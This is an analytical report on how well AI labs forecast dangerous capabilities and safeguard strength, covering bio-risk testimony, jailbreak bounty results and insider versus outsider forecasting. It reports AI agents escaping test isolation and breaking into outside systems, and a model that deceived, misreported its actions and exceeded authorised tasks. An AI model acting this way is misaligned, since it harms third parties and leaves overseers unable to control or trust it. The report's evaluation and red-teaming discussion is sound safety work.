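OpenAI made its forecast on 18 June 2025, 29 days before it launched ChatGPT agent. It had almost certainly built much of the product by then, so the forecast was mostly about something that already existed. It may also have had some test results, because it runs its danger tests during training to get "early and regular snapshots" of a model's abilities. The 25 days between the two Astra announcements measure how long OpenAI took to gather more evidence, but not how far ahead it could predict.

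Public data also gave outsiders good reason to expect that a model would soon reach High in cybersecurity. In its December warning, OpenAI published two models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The odds of success had risen more than eightfold, from 0.37 to 3.2, and another eightfold rise over the next three months would have taken the score to about 96%. Success on these challenges isn't the same as reaching High, however.

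A correct forecast of a likely event earns little credit. Suppose the lab privately gave a 95% chance that it would soon declare a High model, and an outsider who followed the trend gave 80%. When the declaration came, the lab beat the outsider on the log score by log₂(0.95 / 0.80), or about 0.25 bits. About five correct forecasts like that would offset the 1.2 bits that Amodei lost to a hypothetical sceptic on his forecast about code.

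The labs also decide when a model has reached a danger level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that Astra had. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed the previous model on this version and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

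This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI gave for its earlier labels, but it doesn't quite match the definition of the Critical threshold. The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and no human intervention, whereas the announcement describes one browser and one operating system, in sessions that experts led. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but outsiders can't confirm that Astra reached the Critical threshold, even if they accept that it is highly capable at hacking.

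OpenAI probably didn't invent the danger to advertise its model, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release and expected its safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it wanted. A warning can also be valuable even if it took little foresight. OpenAI used its biology warning to announce a July summit on biodefence, and the people it invited needed to know what was coming even if OpenAI already knew.

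### Amodei's forecast about biological attacks

Forecasts made years ahead test foresight more fairly, because the lab can't already have the model. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee about Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks. The study found that AI could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

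Amodei then projected the trend two to three years ahead. He saw "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" if developers didn't put appropriate safeguards in place. He said this could greatly increase the number of people technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

The forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei was forecasting what AI would make possible, so the absence of an attack wouldn't prove him wrong. His forecast assumed that labs wouldn't add safeguards, and the leading labs did. It can still be tested without releasing anything dangerous, unlike OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, because Anthropic runs its danger tests, where it can, on a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

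"Substantial risk" could mean a probability of 20% or 50%. If the predicted danger did not occur, the Brier score would be 0.04 or 0.25 respectively, where lower is better. As with the decision to withhold GPT-2, the warning could be justified at either probability, so even a clear miss would not show that Amodei was wrong to give it.

Amodei later described the forecast more loosely. In November 2024 he said that about a year earlier he had testified that "we might have serious bio risks within two to three years" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), though the testimony was almost 16 months old. He also left out the condition and the demanding claim about *all* the missing pieces, so the 2023 text is the better basis for grading the forecast.

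| Date | Months after the testimony | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 19 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps novices somewhat in one planning study, but every plan still contains critical mistakes |
| May 2025 | 22 | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | 24 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High, without definitive evidence |
| Mid-2025 | About 24 | Novices with AI do no better than others at completing a laboratory workflow |
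| June 2026 | 35 | Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers |

### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

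These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more or one fewer person finishing would have changed the comparison. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by almost 80% to AI nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit and some harm.

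Even a modest benefit compounds over several steps. If AI made success at each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely, it would make finishing all three about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The trial was too small to exclude an effect of that size.

The result does count against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast for the start of the period it covered. If mid-2025 models had supplied everything novices lacked, far more than four in 77 should have finished. Given those numbers, the true completion rate for similar people using AI is very probably below 13%. Models were doing well on written biology tests by then, but Anthropic had warned in February 2025 that such scores might not carry over to the real world, partly because laboratory work also takes practical skill.

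But the trial leaves most of the forecast untested:

- It covered models from the first weeks of a window that stayed open for another year, during which AI improved quickly.
- Its participants were novices. Anthropic's threshold also covers people with a science degree, who may be better at noticing when a model's advice is wrong.
- A determined group could practise for much longer than volunteers in a trial, and could divide the work among its members.
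- An average over 77 people says little about rare successes. If AI enabled one extra person in every 100 to succeed, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of containing no such person.

No comparable trial has tested 2026 models, so the best evidence from the end of the period covered is Anthropic's reporting on its own models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

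Neither finding shows whether Amodei's forecast was right. He was worried about more people becoming capable of an attack, and well-resourced attackers already have many of the skills and materials that others lack. The CB-2 result doesn't refute him either, because a model could supply every missing step for a known weapon without helping anyone invent a new one. The CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, is closer to his forecast, but applying safeguards as a precaution wouldn't show that a model had supplied all the missing steps.

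The forecast should therefore count as a miss for novices in mid-2025 and as unresolved for July 2026. Amodei was right that the risk would grow, since by 2025 both labs took it seriously enough to restrict their products, but he hasn't yet been shown to be right about how much it would grow.

### Forecasts about levels that changed

In the November 2024 interview, Amodei also said he "would not be surprised at all" if Anthropic reached its ASL-3 safety level in 2025, and that some people had worried it might happen in 2024. He would be "very, very surprised" if it took until 2030. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards six months after the interview. His prediction was correct for the safeguards but, as with the February 2025 warning, is unproven for the capability. He added that the timing was "hotly debated within the company", so staff disagreed even though they had seen the same unreleased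 models.

Amodei's forecasts about ASL-4, the next level up, are much harder to score. In April 2024 he thought AI that could replicate and survive in the wild, or strengthen a state's military, might come as soon as 2025, according to This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. The word "might" makes this forecast nearly impossible to score. Anthropic also hadn't fully defined ASL-4 at the time, and Amodei told Fridman that the company deliberately waited until it had reached ASL-3 to do so.

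By November 2024 he was describing ASL-4 differently. For weapons, a model would reach that level if it could help a state that already had expertise, or if it became the main source of the risk. For autonomy, it would reach it by providing "some amount of acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic had recently changed its policy to test autonomy through a model's ability to do that research.

How accurate the April forecast looks could depend on which description a grader uses. In early 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work overall by 15–20%. That would arguably count as some acceleration, so a grader using the newer description could call the forecast nearly right. But it would not show that a model could survive in the wild, so a grader using the original description would have no good evidence that the event had happened.

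Anthropic decided in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 didn't require ASL-4 protections. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and plans for safety work, and its later system cards assess biological and chemical risks against CB-1 and CB-2. Semafor reported that the rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Because both the scale and the consequences of crossing a threshold changed, an announcement under the new policy doesn't clearly show whether a forecast made under the old one was right.

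The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy, but the company dropped persuasion in 2025. If someone had forecast in 2024 that an OpenAI model would reach High in persuasion by the end of 2026, OpenAI's ratings could no longer show whether they were right, because the company stopped assigning models a persuasion level.

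Companies can have good reasons for such changes. Amodei told Fridman that these policies are hard to get right and that Anthropic might revise its own several times a year. A lab should fix a badly drawn threshold. Whenever it replaces one, it could also publish a final judgment of its current models under the old definition, so that old forecasts can still be scored.

Without that, a grader should keep the original wording and record the forecast as "unresolved, scale withdrawn". Deleting such forecasts can badly distort a record. Suppose a lab made 20 forecasts, of which eight came true, four failed and eight had their scale withdrawn. Deleting the last eight would give the lab a success rate of 67%, but the rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how those eight would have turned out.

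## How well safeguards were expected to hold

A risk threshold protects people only if the safeguards it triggers work. A lab tests these safeguards by asking people to attack them for a few weeks, then publishes the result. Anyone who relies on that result is predicting that the safeguards will later hold against far more people with far more time.

Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that produces only one answer is less dangerous.

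### What Anthropic claimed in February 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (3 February 2025) presented a new defence in which AI models called classifiers check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard for two months, offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the most likely total at 4,720 hours, but they warn that the testers' own reports may have inflated it.

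The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too cautious to sell. Anthropic therefore built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The human testers had not attacked this version, so their strong evidence applied only to the prototype, and the evidence for the practical version was mostly automated.

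Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. In nine of their 113 reports, testers got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. They thought many of the high scores came from exploiting the automatic grader rather than beating the classifiers.

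### The public trial

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The trial drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

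Whether this result contradicted Anthropic depends on which claim a grader tests:

| Claim | Did Anthropic make it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No tester found a universal jailbreak of the prototype | Yes | True, but a report of a past result |
| Some universal jailbreaks may get through, but finding them takes far more effort | Yes | First part confirmed within ten days; second part plausible, but the trial included no unguarded model for comparison |
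| Nobody will find a universal jailbreak | No | False within ten days |
| The model will never give harmful information | No | Already false in the first test |

The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after spotting an attack.

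### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of breaking a safeguard, and attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

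None of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, which puts an upper bound of about 1.6% (3/183) on the share of similar people who could find one. For the 339 people in the public trial, that bound works out to five or six. The trial produced one universal jailbreak, which is well within the bound if the two systems were equally hard to break.

The bound is too optimistic for real attackers, because they learn from each refusal. All four people who completed the public trial did so in its last two days. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Learning may explain the late successes, but so may the time needed to work through the eight questions and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day. Whatever the cause, a few days without a success are poor evidence about the following week.

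Counting attempts can also exaggerate how much a test covered. If 100,000 attempts are all variations on 50 ideas, the appropriate upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3/50, or 6% of ideas, than to 0.003% of attempts. After release, one person can publish a method that works and thousands can copy it, so failures come in bursts. A lab would learn more by forecasting how long the first discovery will take and how quickly the lab can respond.

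### Later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid testers to attack the older design and three newer ones. An attack method counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk methods found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
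| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

There is weaker evidence that the final design is harder to break than the older one. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk methods on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Four methods worked on all eight questions with the older design, and none did with the final one, but even without any improvement there would be none about a third of the time. The two intermediate designs also did better than the older one, so the improvement is probably real, but its size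 is uncertain.

Anthropic says that nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the final version. But Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that works on "a majority of target queries", and the one high-risk method their testers found meets that definition, because it got answers to at least six of the eight questions. Anthropic's claim is true if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight.

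The results for the third design, described in a footnote, depended heavily on who did the testing. The paid testers found no method that got the model to answer every question in the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers with more expertise, from outside the programme, did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much effort outside experts needed

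By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen sharply for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase of about that size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who works at the institute, also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Labs therefore have to build protection deliberately and can't assume that their next model will be safer because it is smarter.

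In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six hours needed for a hacking jailbreak aren't directly comparable with the seven for biology, but they are no evidence that the fortyfold increase continued.

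FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated how much it would cost to break the safeguards on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold. A cost estimate is more informative than a label of "safe" or "broken" because it helps show which attackers would be deterred. For example, $14,000 would deter a casual troublemaker but not a well-funded criminal group.

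### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but a dispute over its safeguards soon took it off the market for a time. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

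The government imposed the restrictions after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

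Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that narrow ones affect every safeguard in the industry. The company said it had made this clear at launch, so it can be credited with predicting the narrow jailbreak. It also thought someone would likely find a universal one "eventually", but gave no date.

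Anthropic seems not to have expected a narrow jailbreak to take its model off the market, and it called the resulting order a misunderstanding. No agreed scale existed for judging how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic and several partners began drafting one. Their proposal considers how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If labs adopted such a scale before release, they could forecast how serious the worst jailbreak within a year would be, and outsiders could score those forecasts.

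### Tests that reached real systems

Labs also rely on isolation to keep an agent under test away from real computers. They rarely state a forecast that the isolation will hold, but they assume it will whenever they let an agent practise hacking. At OpenAI, it failed several times in 2026.

From July, OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Another OpenAI model accessed an Australian health database. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the Hugging Face incident involved more than 1,000 agents and that OpenAI also disclosed inappropriate activity on US government websites.

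On 20 September, an agent that should have been working offline during training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then paused training of its most capable models. When it resumed training, it cut off the models' internet access, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November.

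Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs stayed isolated, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Even if each run had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, a lab that carried out 20,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one escape. The September failure reflects worse on OpenAI's foresight than the July one, because by then the company knew that its isolation could fail.

AISI, a government body, also published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its hacking tests, and in October it described security changes to its evaluations.

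### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, which implies that it expected the model to be fit for release by then. It shelved the model in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

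The model had also become better at sustaining its effort when a task became difficult. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

In the UK institute's simulations, the released GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, the result suggests that staying within authorised limits was already a problem before GPT-6.1.

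OpenAI expected to have an updated Astra fit for release by the end of October. It released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 17 days late.

### The labs' reply

Labs can reply that their own testing and disclosure revealed many of these failures. Anthropic paid people to break its classifiers and published the results. It says it wants to find major jailbreaks, with its safety partners, before malicious users do. The reply is most convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public could use the model, and much less so for the Hugging Face incident, where the agents had already broken into another company's systems.

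Outsiders also found problems that the labs had missed. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and AISI, working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biosecurity, found dozens of weaknesses, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks.

A grader should credit a lab for finding and reporting a failure, but still mark the original expectation as wrong. No one should rank labs by how many failures they disclose, because a company that tested little and published nothing would rank first.

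## Whether insiders forecast better than outsiders

People disagree about how much inside access helps forecasters. Lab staff can use a model months before the public does and can read test results that outsiders may never see. But many of the wrong forecasts described so far, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, came from people with that access.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said that traders "having an edge to the market is a good thing", and that his site gives them a financial reason to reveal what they know. On this view, someone who has already used a lab's next model should make better forecasts about it.

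Others think insiders' position distorts their judgment. Ryan Greenblatt objected to Amodei's code forecast partly because Anthropic gains when AI progress looks fast. Enthusiasm can also mislead people who have no financial interest. In Epoch AI's analysis of a forecasting survey, the writer admits to being what economists often complain about, a "technologist" who overestimates the importance of the technology.

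Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubts that insiders know much that stays both secret and important for long. In *How useful is the information you get*, he and Anders estimate that working at a frontier lab gives people about two and a half months of foresight over outsiders.

Each view implies a different pattern of results, though all three patterns could appear at once. If access helps, a lab's staff should beat equally skilled outsiders on questions about that lab. If insiders are biased, their errors should tend to favour the company or make the technology look better than it is. If inside information quickly goes out of date, insiders should do well on questions about next month but hardly better than anyone else on questions about the year after next.

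### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires insiders and outsiders to answer the same question on the same day, under resolution criteria set in advance. A forecaster who answers three months later has three more months of public news, which may help more than any inside information.

The organisers also need an answer from everyone in both groups. A lab's public statements reflect only some of what its staff believe, so staff may have made good forecasts privately even when the public one was bad. Ideally, the questions should also be about outcomes the lab doesn't control, since an employee who correctly predicts a launch date may already have seen the schedule.

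The log score puts a limit on what access can add. Suppose that outsiders are well calibrated and give an event a probability *p*. Someone who knew the answer for certain would beat them by an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

Learning the answer for certain would improve a well-calibrated outsider's expected log score by 1 bit if their forecast was 50%, but by only 0.47 bits if it was 90% and 0.19 bits if it was 97%. Real inside information is rarely certain. If it is equally likely to move a 50% forecast to 80% or to 20%, and the new forecasts are well calibrated, the expected improvement is 0.28 bits. A test of whether inside access improves forecasts should therefore use questions on which outsiders are unsure.

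Nobody has published a comparison that meets all these conditions. The best evidence is outsiders' scores without matching insider forecasts, surveys that include lab employees but can't yet be scored by employer, and some suspicious bets.

### How outsiders did in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most of the forecasters were outsiders without access to the labs' secrets, but they followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast.

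| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
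| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two rows show two starting levels because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after its release. Some people who forecast slower progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to base their forecasts on the older figure.

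The median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a hacking test. From the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI's writer suspects that many judged how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Many also thought that labs would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they would attract scrutiny. Lab employees should have been better able than outsiders to predict whether their companies would do that.

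Inside information could have corrected only part of the error in the revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's 3.4-fold growth to that estimate gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. An employee in OpenAI's finance team would have known that company's newer figure, but not that total revenue would then grow about 4.8-fold. A year later, Anthropic's growth surprised its own managers.

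The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for hacking would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could be settled.) The average Brier score is

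$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three questions can't show that the forecasters lacked skill, especially as one company decided all three outcomes. Epoch AI thinks the main error was to underestimate how much models could help people without expertise to create biological threats. OpenAI's high rating was a precaution at first, so the forecasters were clearly wrong about the company's decision but less clearly wrong about the danger.

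Over a year of short-range forecasts, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. Their accuracy therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older contest with a better design, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included domain experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

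The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result that occurred | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
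| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If each group figure is scored as one person's forecast, the average log penalty is 2.2 bits for the experts and 3.7 for the superforecasters, which means the typical result was almost three times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But all four results depend on the progress of language models, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

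Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The questions on green technology help explain why. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

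In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Their better result on AI could reflect knowledge of the subject, or a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in this case. The same doubt applies to lab employees who forecast rapid progress in AI.

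The tournament's organisers chose these experts for their knowledge of a subject, not because they worked at a lab. The results therefore compare subject experts with skilled forecasters and don't measure the effect of having inside access to a lab.

Access to unreleased models might have helped forecasters in the tournament. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training about seven months before its release in March 2023. That means the initial training ended in the middle of the tournament. GPT-4 later scored 86% on MMLU. An OpenAI employee who had tried the model by October 2022 would have had good reason to assign high scores on that test a much higher probability than the experts' 25%. If the employee had said 90%, they would have beaten the experts on that question by log₂(0.90 / 0.25), or about 1.8 bits.

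Individual participants, whether experts or superforecasters, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both groups easily beat the public, so an insider who does the same may still know nothing beyond what those rules would predict. Taking the median of many forecasts also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over an individual's. Comparing one chief executive's forecast with the median of 421 people's is therefore unfair to the executive, even if he knows more than any of them.

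### A comparison that flatters OpenAI

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, and it declared one at that level 29 days later. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey had given such a declaration a 30% chance. OpenAI seems to have been much the better forecaster:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
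| Survey median, around the start of 2025 | 30% | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| OpenAI's "we expect", if it means 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| An imaginary outsider asked on 18 June 2025 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.74 |

OpenAI's forecast scored 1.4 bits better than the survey's, but OpenAI made it about five months later, when the product was almost certainly well under way. The public also knew more by then. Anthropic had activated comparable safeguards in May, so a careful outsider might have raised the survey's 30% to something like 60% by June. OpenAI's lead over that outsider would be only 0.4 bits, with the other 1 bit due to the later date.

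Even 0.4 bits may be too high, because OpenAI itself decided when to declare the level. The survey's forecasters also had to answer every question on a fixed list with a deadline of 31 December, while OpenAI chose one risk to warn about and set no deadline. A fair comparison would have asked OpenAI's safety staff the survey's questions at the same time as everyone else.

### What lab employees predict in surveys

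*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys: the wording affects the answers, the people who agree to take part may be unusual, and a number in the question can pull forecasts towards it. The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey may have had this last effect. Asking the same people repeatedly helps, because it shows who changes their mind for good reasons.

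*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. Of these, 76 work in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia. The panel also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, so insiders and outsiders answer the same questions in the same month, which is most of what a fair test of their forecasts needs.

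The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores yet for the industry experts on its panel, or for employees of particular labs. When its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported on the panel's fourth survey, the institute was still looking forward to identifying the panel's most accurate members.

The institute has published comparisons of the groups' predictions, which differ little. In its first three surveys, it compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

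This is some evidence against the idea that AI companies are full of people with wildly optimistic views. It is weaker evidence about people with access, because they make up only about a quarter of the industry group. If the 20 employees of leading companies gave an event 50% on average and the other 56 industry experts gave it 30%, the group's average would be 35%, so a 20-point effect of access or bias would shift that average by only about 5 points.

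One question in the fourth survey nearly tested, by accident, whether access to unreleased models improves forecasts. Panel members forecast the best score that AI would reach in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert forecast was 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, solving five of 15 problems. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so for the first three weeks some OpenAI employees could probably have tried a model that outsiders couldn't. If any of them were on the panel, their answers from those weeks would be worth comparing with everyone else's, although a single result on such a small set of problems would be weak evidence.

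In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of companies that build frontier AI models, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The questions concern 2030 and 2050, so nobody can score the answers yet.

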